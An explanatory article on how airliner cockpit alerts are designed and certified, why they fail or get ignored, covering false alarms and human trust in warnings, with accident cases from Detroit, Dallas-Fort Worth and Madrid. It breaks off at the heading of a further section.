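# Cockpit Warnings That Fail, Flood or Go Unheard, and What They Teach About Alerts from Machine-Learning Systems

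## How does an airliner decide when to warn its crew?

An airliner's crew alerting system draws the pilots' attention to abnormal conditions, such as a fire in the cargo hold or a speed too low for safe flight. It consists of sensors, computers that apply fixed rules to the sensor readings, and the alerts themselves, which are lights, sounds, spoken words and vibrations. Manufacturers aim for a "dark and quiet" flight deck, where nothing lights up or sounds while every system works normally, so that any alert indicates an abnormal condition.

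Engineers write the rules for cockpit alerts by hand, and regulators review them before an aircraft type may carry passengers. Even so, in some accidents the alerts stayed silent, stopped while the danger continued, came in overwhelming numbers, or sounded without the pilots noticing. Deciding when to warn the crew is harder with software that learns its behaviour from data, because nobody has written down the conditions under which its output goes wrong.

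### From sensor to sound

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types in the United States. Its advisory circular for manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), treats an alert as a chain running from the sensor to the pilot's senses. A loss of hydraulic pressure illustrates the links. Airliners move their control surfaces and landing gear with pressurized fluid, commonly at about 3,000 pounds per square inch, and they carry more than one hydraulic system so that a single leak cannot disable the controls. Suppose a pipe bursts in one of these systems.

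A sensor in the pipework turns the falling pressure into an electrical signal, which a computer reads many times a second. Before using a reading, the computer runs a validity check to decide whether to trust it. The check may fail because a broken wire gives a value that no real pressure could produce, or because two sensors on the same pipe disagree. Where there are several sensors, the FAA accepts that the loss of one may not concern the crew, but where there is only one, its failure should itself produce an alert. Designers have to make the check strict enough to stop a broken sensor from triggering an alert about a healthy system, but not so strict that it rejects a true reading and prevents the alert that reading should have triggered.

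A trusted reading must still cross a threshold to trigger an alert. For the burst pipe, the threshold is the pressure below which the system can no longer work. There is usually a short delay as well, so that a momentary dip does not set off the alert.

Even then, inhibit logic can keep the alert from the crew. *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), a NASA study of five aircraft types, gives the example of an air-conditioning unit that trips as the aircraft accelerates through 80 knots on takeoff, when the crew doesn't need to see that light. The FAA also recommends inhibits where one failure would produce a string of messages. If a hydraulic pump has stopped only because its engine has, a single engine-shutdown message (an "umbrella message") should replace the separate ones for pump, generator and bleed air. If two hydraulic systems fail, a "collector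 message" should replace the two individual ones, because losing both requires a different procedure from losing one.

Berman and colleagues distinguish inhibition, which applies to alerts that are correct but unwelcome, from suppression, in which the logic withholds or withdraws an alert because the data behind it look invalid. The two can look the same to a pilot.

If other alerts are active, the computer next has to rank this one. The usual order puts time-critical warnings such as "pull up" first, then other warnings, then less urgent alerts. Sounds must be limited more strictly than text because two voices at once can make both unintelligible, so the FAA advises playing one sound at a time and letting each finish before the next begins, unless the wait would delay the crew's response to something more urgent. An interrupted alert may sound again afterwards if its cause persists.

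The crew learns of the burst pipe only at the last step, typically from an amber light, a chime and a line of text naming the system and the fault.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

US rules sort alerts into three levels by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act. The examples of warnings and cautions below come from the NASA report *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019).

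| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | Attention-getting signals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know at once, act at once | Red | At least two senses | Stall, ground proximity, cabin altitude, takeoff configuration |
| Caution | Know at once, act soon after | Amber or yellow | At least two senses | Low airspeed, unreliable airspeed, autothrottle disconnection |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps act later | Any except red or green | Usually one sense | Airspeed mismatch on the Boeing 767 from 1995 |

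An alert's level is a judgement and can change, as the last example shows. Boeing first presented disagreement between airspeed readings on the 767 as an advisory, using only text. In 1997 it raised the alert to a caution, with light and sound.

Most modern airliners have a master warning light and a master caution light in front of each pilot. The lights show only how urgent a problem is, so the pilots look elsewhere for the details. Each light is also a button, and pressing it when lit typically turns it off, silences many of the alert sounds and readies the system for the next alert. A few hazards leave too little time to look for details, so each has its own voice or tone. The FAA, summarising studies that do not quite agree, puts the useful limit at fewer than ten unique tones.

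### ECAM, EICAS and the Boeing 737

In jets of the 1960s and 1970s, alerts were scattered around the cockpit, and each new system added more. Boeing responded in the early 1980s with the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS) on the 757 and 767, which gathers messages about failed systems on one screen that both pilots can see. The Airbus counterpart is the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM). Mumaw and colleagues note that central alerting was also used to argue for removing the flight engineer, the third crew member, who had monitored the systems.

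Cockpits differ in how they present the same burst pipe to the crew. On an Airbus A320, according to Berman and colleagues, the upper ECAM screen shows the name of the failure with the steps to take beneath it, and the lower screen shows a diagram of the affected system. Each step disappears once the crew has done it. If a failure that Airbus ranked in advance as more serious occurs halfway through, its steps replace those on the screen, and the unfinished ones return later.

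On a Boeing 777, a new EICAS message appears above the others of its level. Its checklist opens on a separate screen when a pilot presses a button. If several things fail at once, the pilot gets a list of checklists grouped by level and chooses which to do first, whereas the A320's software sets the order.

The 737 has no such screen. The master caution light comes on, a smaller light beside it names the area of the aircraft, and the pilots search the overhead panel for the amber light that identifies the fault. Cautions generally have no sound either. AVweb's *MAX 10 Held Up Over Crew Alerting System* describes the 737 as the only Boeing that still has a decentralised system designed in the 1960s.

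The reason is largely legal. A new version of an existing type can keep the rules under which the regulator approved an earlier version, unless the changes count as "significant", and Boeing has certified each 737 as a new version of the one before. The 747-400 of 1989 warned of low airspeed with a light, a tone and a message, while the 737 Next Generation, which entered service in 1998, had only amber markings on the speed display until Boeing offered an optional voice warning in 2010. Boeing has put the cost of a full upgrade at $10 billion, according to AVweb. Aviation Week's *Boeing Says Data Does Not Support 737 Alerting Change* reports Boeing's argument that adding a new system to a design with such a good safety record is itself too risky. Congress set a deadline for aircraft without such a system in 2020 and relaxed it for the 737 MAX in 2022.

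Centralisation covered only failures of aircraft systems, and this limit matters more for accidents than the 737's missing screen. Alerts about where the aircraft is going and how fast, such as those for low airspeed, bank angle, terrain and stall, were added one by one, each with its own mix of voices, tones and lights. Mumaw and colleagues suspect that designers assumed the pilot flying was already watching speed and attitude closely. They know of no document that records this assumption, but the late arrival of these alerts is consistent with it.

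### What the rule requires

Section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1322) governs flight crew alerts. The 1977 version dealt mainly with the colours of individual lights. The FAA replaced it because integrated alerts that combine sight, sound and touch do more to help a crew notice a problem and decide what to do. The new version, which took effect in January 2011 and appears in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sets two requirements that bear on almost every failure in later accidents. An alert must give the crew the information to identify the condition and determine the right action, if there is one. It must also be easy to detect and understand under all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided".

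The rule governs how alerts behave, while other regulations determine which hazards must have one. Mumaw and colleagues found that the FAA had set no requirement for some flight-path hazards, including low airspeed, so manufacturers chose the alert level themselves.

The FAA distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system working as designed, in a situation where the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. Both distract the crew, add to their workload and make errors more likely. The FAA warns that if unwanted alerts are frequent, pilots lose confidence in the system over time and may ignore a real alert. This is one reason designers do not set every threshold low. Another is that when hazards are rare, even a small rate of unwanted alerts can outnumber the real ones.

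The rule therefore requires designers to minimise the effects of both. If a failed alerting system produces a sound that interferes with flying, the pilots must have a way to silence it, but not one so easy to reach that they might use it by reflex. The cockpit must then show plainly that the alert is off. Pulling a circuit breaker cannot be the primary way to silence the alert. The FAA also asks manufacturers to look for single faults that could disable a function and its alert together, since the crew would then lose both without any indication.

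### Angle of attack and stall

The most frequent hazard in the accident studies is the stall, which is a loss of lift from the wing, not an engine stopping. A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Lift grows with that angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow separates from the top of the wing and much of the lift disappears. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to support the same weight, so low airspeed often precedes a stall, but a wing can stall at any speed if the pilot pulls back hard enough on the controls. The critical angle shrinks as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the threshold for a stall warning must change with speed.

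To recover from a stall, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack by lowering the nose, even when the aircraft is already falling. Sensors on the side of the fuselage, usually small vanes that turn with the airflow, measure this angle. On Boeing aircraft, a motor shakes the control column as the angle nears the critical value. Pilots can both feel and hear this stick shaker, which Boeing has fitted since the earliest 737s. The A320 makes a cricket sound instead.

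### Where alerts fail

Each step in the process can fail in a different way. An alert may never come because the aircraft has none for that hazard, or because a sensor or the logic has failed. It may come too late. Mumaw and colleagues cite a Boeing 777 whose pilots noticed the low-speed alert when the aircraft was about 120 feet above the runway, too low to recover. An alert may also stop for the wrong reason. The rule requires an alert to end when its cause does, so a crew will naturally assume that silence means the problem is over, but an alert can also stop because the logic now treats a sensor's readings as invalid.

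Crews can also miss an alert when several others go off at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that one faulty angle-of-attack reading on the 737 MAX had set off a stick shaker together with messages about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. It also found that Boeing had not simulated this combination when it tested pilots' responses to the nose-down trim that the faulty reading caused. Even when an alert works and no others compete with it, the crew may not notice it or may mistake it for something else. On the 737, the same horn signalled both a loss of cabin pressure and a wrong takeoff configuration. A separate light to help crews tell the two apart came only in 2011, after an accident in 2005.

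The fullest count of how often each of these happens begins with Randall Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, a 2017 paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. Mumaw started with 132 fatal accidents to large western-built airliners, nearly all between 2002 and 2014, and seven serious incidents without deaths. From these 139 events, Mumaw chose 64, preferring the largest aircraft, and had analysed 46 by publication. For each hazard, Mumaw looked for where the steps from danger to recovery had failed. Of the 46 events, 42 showed a problem with alerting.

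The 2019 report applied much the same method to 28 events in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's speed, energy or attitude. The two sets of events overlap, so the later report is a closer look and does not independently confirm the earlier one. Some events involved more than one hazard.

| Where the response broke down | Mumaw, 42 events | Mumaw and colleagues, 28 events |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, or none in time | 17 | 17 |
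| Alert not detected | 11 | 10 |
| Alert not understood | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong action chosen | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong priority given | 0 | 0 |
| Right action, poorly carried out | 4 | 5 |
| Total hazards | 54 | 52 |

In 20 of the 54 cases the crew noticed and understood the alert but then did the wrong thing, or did the right thing badly, so "42 of 46" is not a count of defective warning systems. Whether to blame the alert in those cases depends partly on how failure is defined. Mumaw's definition is broad, since it counts an alert as successful only if it leads to the right response. That view has some merit for bank angle alerts. The voice said "bank angle" without indicating which way to roll, four crews rolled further from level, and Boeing later added an arrow and a spoken direction. The broad view is less convincing for the stick shaker. Nine of the 13 crews who had one responded in quite the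 wrong way, and in two cases nobody had trained the crew to respond to a stall warning.

About half the failures happened at an earlier stage, and the crew never became aware of the danger. Low airspeed is the clearest example in the 2017 figures. Of 11 low-airspeed events, seven had no alert, one had an alert that malfunctioned, and three had a purely visual alert that the crew didn't see. Nine of the 11 went on to the edge of a stall. The ground proximity events are more puzzling, because those alerts are loud and persistent, yet in five of 12 events the crew kept flying towards the terrain while the alert was active. These failures also occur on newer aircraft. In the 2019 report, eight of the 22 missing or undetected alerts on aircraft of known age were on aircraft built in the 2000s.

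Both studies rest on judgements made from accident reports, so they cover only flights where the alert did not prevent an accident. Nobody has published how often crews hear the same alerts and recover, so the counts cannot give a failure rate. They are still relevant to how regulators approve alerts. In Mumaw's experience, certification relies heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts, gives much weight to the mere presence of an alert, and seldom examines the whole sequence from the alert to the crew's response.

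## Why not set warnings to sound at the slightest doubt?

A missed stall warning can lead to hundreds of deaths, while a false one takes some of the crew's attention. But serious hazards are rare, so if every threshold were low enough for an alert to sound at the first sign of danger, almost all the alerts would be false. In experiments, people who hear many false alerts often respond to the true ones late or not at all. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists later adopted, provides a way to calculate where the threshold should be.

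### Four outcomes and one threshold

Each time an alerting system checks for a hazard, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

"False alarm" here means any alert given when the hazard is absent, even if every sensor is working. The FAA's term "false alert" is narrower.

Errors occur because the same reading can come from a dangerous situation or a harmless one. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which doctors measure to detect glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly diagnose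 some healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones.

The theory separates this choice of threshold from sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes the two conditions. A better sensor, or a good combination of several, reduces the overlap and can make both kinds of error rarer, whereas moving the threshold makes one rarer and the other more common. In an example from breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues suppose that a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would raise those figures to 95 and 50.

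The best threshold depends on how common the hazard is and on what each error costs:

S = (probability of no hazard ÷ probability of hazard) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

S is the strength of evidence needed for an alert, measured as how many times more probable the reading would be if the hazard were present than if it were absent. In the full formula, the harm from each error also includes the benefit lost by not deciding correctly.

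If a hazard occurs on one flight in 100,000, the odds against it are 99,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, S is about 100, and the alert should sound only when a reading is at least 100 times more probable with the hazard than without it. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, S falls to about 1. Sounding the alert at the slightest doubt means setting S far below 1, which makes sense only if a miss is many millions of times worse than a false alarm.

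Few organisations like to state such a ratio, but Swets and colleagues point out that every threshold implies one, even if nobody has worked it out.

### When the hazard is rare

Even an alerting system that detects 99% of cases of the same hazard and gives only one false alarm per 1,000 flights would produce mostly false alarms. In 10 million flights, the hazard occurs 100 times, and the system catches 99 of these. It also gives about 10,000 false alarms on the other flights, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts, or about 1%, are true.

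Perfect detection would hardly change that share, since it would add just one true alert. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. If a better sensor cut them tenfold, to one per 10,000 flights, while still detecting 99% of cases, about 9% of alerts would be true.

A designer without a better sensor can get the same reduction by raising the threshold, but will miss more hazards. The table shows how many more, assuming that readings with and without the hazard follow bell curves of equal width. The last column applies the formula in reverse to find the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm at which each threshold would be best.

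| False alarms | Hazards detected | Alerts that are true | Best if a miss costs, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 flights | 99% | 1% | About 13,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 flights | 95.5% | 9% | About 420 |
| 1 per 100,000 flights | 87.5% | 47% | About 22 |

So even a threshold that misses only one hazard in eight leaves more than half the alerts false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the general point that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often produce few true warnings. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) reaches the same conclusion about cars. A system that makes thousands of judgements per flight also needs a far lower error rate for each one, which is a particular difficulty for learned systems that analyse every camera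 frame.

According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems in 2000 still commonly specified a high detection rate but no false-alarm rate. A few years earlier, the FAA had ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. Officials were asking whether one true alert in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

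### Crying wolf

When people stop responding to an alert after many false alarms, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. These people hear the alert but doubt it, unlike those experiencing inattentional deafness, who are so absorbed in a task that they don't notice the sound.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered nearly every alarm or almost none.

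Probability matching, which here means answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy when a person can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers three in four at random is right only 62.5% of the time. If only 25% are true, someone who matches that rate will ignore about three-quarters of the real hazards.

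Frequent false warnings also slow people's responses. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slowly when 25% were. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students did mental arithmetic while checking containers in a simulated chemical plant. A red light marked containers that might be faulty, and the share of red lights that were correct ranged from 10 to 90% between groups. By the second block of 100 containers, students in the 10% group were answering only about 16% of the alarms, while those in the 70 and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms.

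Ignoring alarms was often sensible in that experiment. Students lost two points whether they passed a faulty container or reworked a good one, and they could use the time saved on alarms to earn points on the arithmetic. The risks and benefits of ignoring a fire warning are very different for a pilot, so the percentages do not apply to the cockpit.

In the next experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check the underlying data before deciding. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. When another task competed for the students' attention, the benefit weakened and they ignored more alarms again. Crews cannot check some cockpit alerts this way, including those from smoke detectors in places they cannot see.

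### Compliance and reliance

An alerting system also affects people when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer had students classify items in a simulated production plant using a warning indicator. The results suggested two kinds of trust, which Meyer developed further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). They are compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means taking silence as a sign that all is well and so feeling free to attend to something else.

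If false alarms damaged only compliance and misses damaged only reliance, a designer could choose which to protect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the effects are separate in this way. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

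As expected, misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures kept watching the gauge, and their tracking suffered. But when an alert did sound, they responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, while the group with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.9 seconds. Their tracking was also worse than the unaided group's before any alert had sounded, even though their aid never missed a failure and they had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce trust in the whole aid because they are obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed.

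This was a small test of an extreme case, with about eight students per group and false alarms in four-fifths of the trials without a failure. A milder case produced the opposite result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. The pilots performed better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. Some extra false alarms can therefore be worth accepting, especially where a miss is the more serious error.

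### How unreliable can an aid be?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which people do better with no aid. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance or made no clear difference, and fitted a line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with an uncertainty range of 63 to 77%.

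Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *Separation Management*, an FAA technical note, this time measuring the size of each effect. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. The crossing point was similar, at 65%, but the uncertainty range was now 39 to 72%. Only two of the studies contained any results in which the aid made performance worse, and without them no crossing point could have been estimated. Both came from one research group using very similar tasks.

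A second problem makes the 70% figure almost useless for cockpit warnings. Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including every correct silence. The system in the base-rate example is therefore right on 99.9% of flights, far above 70%, although 99% of its alerts are false. Rein and colleagues met the same problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft for air traffic controllers. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted a large set of correct silences, but failed when they counted none. They also found no reliable link between the share of an aid's alerts that are true and the aid's benefit.

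### False alarms in real control rooms

Air traffic controllers work with far more false alarms than most laboratory participants would tolerate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at centres handling aircraft en route. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%, respectively. At one West African centre, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

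In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. If the laboratory results applied directly, controllers at those facilities should have responded worse, but controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

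Five facilities are a small sample, but the finding fits the experiments in which people could check an alarm for themselves. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar throughout and can quickly see whether a conflict is real. They may also understand why a nuisance alert occurred, whereas most laboratory false alarms come at random. Similarly, Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish car collision warnings that make no sense to the driver from those that are merely unnecessary. So the cry-wolf effect is a greater danger for alerts that the crew can neither check nor explain.

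### The price of preventing false alerts

Designers can avoid part of the trade-off between false alarms and misses by using more evidence instead of raising the threshold. Validity checks and many inhibits are meant to do this. If a validity check in the base-rate example removed nine-tenths of the false alarms but also blocked two of the 99 true alerts, the share of alerts that are true would rise from 1% to about 9%. Raising the threshold enough to reach the same share would lose three or four true alerts.

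On these figures the check is well worth using on average, but the average doesn't show when the losses occur. A validity check typically rejects readings that normal flight would not produce. An aircraft in serious trouble may produce such readings, so the check is most likely to block a true alert when the danger is extreme. An inhibit also silences the alert for a real hazard that arises while the inhibit is active. If a faulty sensor gives the computer the wrong phase of flight, the inhibit may be active when the crew needs the alert.

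These errors are also harder to discover than false alarms. Crews hear false alarms and report them, so a manufacturer soon learns where another check might help. A check that would block a true alert can remain in service for years before the hazard occurs and anyone finds out.

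## Why did takeoff configuration warnings stay silent?

The takeoff configuration warning sounds when pilots begin a takeoff with the flaps, or another control the takeoff depends on, in the wrong position. A fault in the warning can stay hidden for a long time because crews set everything correctly on almost every flight, so they hear nothing whether or not it works. At Detroit in 1987, Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 and Madrid in 2008, crews forgot to set the flaps in aircraft whose warning did not work, and 324 people died in the three crashes.

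### What the warning checks

Flaps extend from the back of the wing and slats from the front. They let the wing produce enough lift at takeoff speed, and without them an airliner may stall a few feet above the runway. The warning also covers the brakes, the spoilers (panels on top of the wing that reduce lift) and the trim (the angle of the small wing at the tail, which affects how easily the nose rises).

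The aircraft at Detroit and Madrid were both McDonnell Douglas MD-82s. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1988), describes their takeoff warning in its report on the Detroit crash. Before takeoff, the crew enters the planned flap setting into a small computer. If the flap handle doesn't match that setting, a horn sounds for a second and a recorded voice says "flaps". The voice makes similar calls for the other controls, and if several are wrong, it names each in turn.

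The warning becomes active when a pilot pushes the throttle levers to the takeoff position, regardless of engine power. It must be off in flight, because crews retract the flaps soon after takeoff and would otherwise hear the horn on every climb. On the MD-82, an electrically operated switch called the R2-5 relay cuts the warning's power when the nose landing gear, no longer compressed by the aircraft's weight, extends at liftoff. This is an inhibit like those on other alerts, and it works only if the systems correctly register whether the aircraft is on the ground.

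### Northwest 255: a warning without power

Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit for Phoenix on 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. It rolled from side to side, hit a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The pilots had not done the taxi checklist, which included confirming the flap setting.

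The cockpit voice recorder had picked up a stall warning but no takeoff warning. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) explains how investigators used the stall warning to find the fault. The box that produces the MD-82's audible alerts contains three power supplies, each with its own circuit breaker. The second supply powers the takeoff warning and the captain's stall voice, while the third powers the first officer's stall voice. When both stall voices sound, one lags slightly and the pilots hear an echo. The Detroit recording had no echo. The filaments in the first officer's stall lights had also stretched, as hot filaments do on impact, but the captain's had not. Together, these findings show that the second supply was not working.

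The box had a self-test and a fail light in the cockpit, but the light stayed dark. The self-test compared the power going into each supply with the power coming out, so if none went in, it treated the lack of output as normal. When investigators opened the same circuit breaker on a similar aircraft, its fail light didn't come on either.

Investigators concluded that power had stopped at that breaker but did not determine why. Someone could have opened it to silence another alert on the same supply. It could have tripped on a brief overload, or a film on its contacts could have blocked the current while it still looked closed. The breaker was behind the captain's seat, and the first officer had checked the panels there in about two seconds. The warning had worked earlier that day, when a pilot riding in the cockpit heard "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft taxied at Saginaw.

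McDonnell Douglas had installed the fail light so that mechanics would know to replace the box if it had an internal fault. The manufacturer's failure analysis wrongly stated that a loss of input power would also turn the light on, and the FAA approved the analysis. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved a correct version too, "because it's a non-essential system," as pilots had other ways to check the flaps.

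The NTSB asked the FAA to have the light modified to come on when a supply lost power. It also wanted guidelines on how critical each audible warning is and how thoroughly the system should monitor itself. Manufacturers and the FAA had often settled these questions by negotiation. Northwest's crews had been testing the takeoff warning mainly when they took over an aircraft. Sixteen days after the crash, McDonnell Douglas advised airlines to test it before leaving the gate on every flight.

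### Delta 1141: a switch that worked some of the time

A year later, on 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 took off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted. The crew had not set the flaps, and the warning did not sound. The plane crashed after about 22 seconds in the air, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The crew had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

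NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) traces the silence to the switch that detects when the throttles move forward. A button on a small metal tab presses the switch, but someone had bent the tab so far that the button could slide past without pressing properly. The contacts inside the switch were also contaminated. At the crash site, the switch failed to close on the first two attempts, and in later tests it worked only some of the time. The maintenance manual allowed mechanics to bend the tab by at most 5¼ degrees, but a Boeing service bulletin on the same adjustment gave no limit.

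A switch that fails to close leaves the circuit in the same state as when the throttles are at idle, so even a monitor that checked the power supply would have found nothing wrong. One sign of trouble came three weeks before the crash, when maintenance records described the warning horn as weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced the horn, the easiest part to reach, and the system passed its test. The repair shop cleaned the old horn's contacts, found that it worked and returned it to stock. The NTSB could not determine whether anyone had inspected the rest of the system.

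After the Detroit crash, the FAA wrote a bulletin telling its inspectors to have airlines' takeoff warnings and test procedures reviewed. Headquarters approved it in June 1988, and it reached the office responsible for Delta on 30 August, the day before the Delta crash. The inspector mailed it to the airline two weeks after that crash. The NTSB thought faster delivery might have led someone to find the fault. That is possible, but an intermittent switch can pass a test and fail at the next takeoff, as this one may have done after the new horn was installed.

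Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the NTSB voted 4 to 1 to blame both the crew and the failed warning. The pilots' union called the evidence circumstantial, according to Deseret News' *Crew blamed in 1988 crash of Delta airliner bound for S.L* (1989). The board recommended an engineering study of the 727's warning, modifications based on that study, and a test of the warning before each flight.

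### Spanair 5022: the overheated probe

Spanair flight 5022 was due to leave Madrid for Gran Canaria on 20 August 2008. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), describes two attempts to depart. On the first, the pilots set the flaps to 11 degrees and taxied to the runway, where they noticed that an outside air temperature probe was reading far too high, reaching 104°C. They went back to the stand.

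The probe has a heater that prevents icing in flight and should be off on the ground. The R2-5 relay controls both this heater and the takeoff warning, through separate pairs of contacts. On the ground, current through the relay's coil should keep the heater off and the warning available. If the relay stays in its in-flight position on the ground, the heater comes on and the warning cannot sound.

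The flight recorder showed six episodes of high probe temperature in three days. Crews logged three of them, and the aircraft had taken off each time until the last. Mechanics ran tests, and the aircraft passed them. The troubleshooting pages of the manufacturer's manual covered a probe that stayed cold in flight but not one that was hot on the ground, although a wiring diagram elsewhere showed the heater's connection to the relay.

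At Madrid, a mechanic checked the list of equipment an airliner may fly without. The list permitted departure without probe heating if no icing was forecast, so the mechanics pulled the heater's circuit breaker. This ended the temperature problem but also removed the only obvious sign of a fault in the relay. A flight attendant travelling in the cockpit asked whether "the relay had been replaced". The first officer answered that it had been pulled, probably meaning the breaker.

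The breaker also powered a panel that the autothrottle needed for takeoff. The autothrottle will not enter its takeoff mode with the flap lever fully up, so its failure to engage could have alerted the pilots to their mistake. But they already expected it not to work because of the pulled breaker.

When the first officer reached the flap item on the checklist after engine start, the captain asked for a call to air traffic control to get permission to taxi, and the crew skipped the item. They missed another chance to catch the error during the taxi checklist. In the final check, the first officer read out "eleven", the intended flap setting, although the flaps were at zero. No takeoff warning sounded. The stick shaker and stall voice started four seconds after the nose wheel left the ground, and the first officer asked whether an engine had failed. The aircraft climbed no higher than 40 feet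 before it hit the ground, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

CIAIAC had the relay examined three times between June 2009 and March 2011 but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. Earlier cases gave good grounds for suspecting the relay. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* notes many on other aircraft in which probe heating faults had accompanied a takeoff warning that did not work. In 2007, another aircraft of the same family took off from Lanzarote with the wrong configuration and landed safely. Mechanics had found the breaker for its left ground-sensing relay tripped the day before that flight, according to CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009).

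The NTSB tested the possibilities on a parked MD-88, a close relative of the accident aircraft. Defense Daily reported that the takeoff warning worked normally with only the heater's breaker open but did not sound with the relay's breaker open. So pulling the heater's breaker probably did not disable the warning at Madrid. But a fault in the relay's heater contacts alone could also have heated the probe, in which case a separate fault would have had to disable the warning. In a letter in Flight Safety Foundation's *Know Your Systems*, a reader argues that a better understanding of the hot probe might have prevented the accident. Even if the relay did not disable the warning, tracing its connection to both the heater and the warning would have given the mechanics a reason to test the warning.

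The manufacturer's 1987 advice to test the warning before every flight should have made such a reason unnecessary. *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, states that the FAA made the test compulsory after the Detroit crash. But according to Thomasnet's *NTSB Makes Safety Recommendations to FAA*, the NTSB was still asking the FAA to require the test on this family of aircraft after the Madrid crash. The NTSB also proposed, as one option, a certification standard under which no single failure could disable the warning.

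### Two crews who heard the horn

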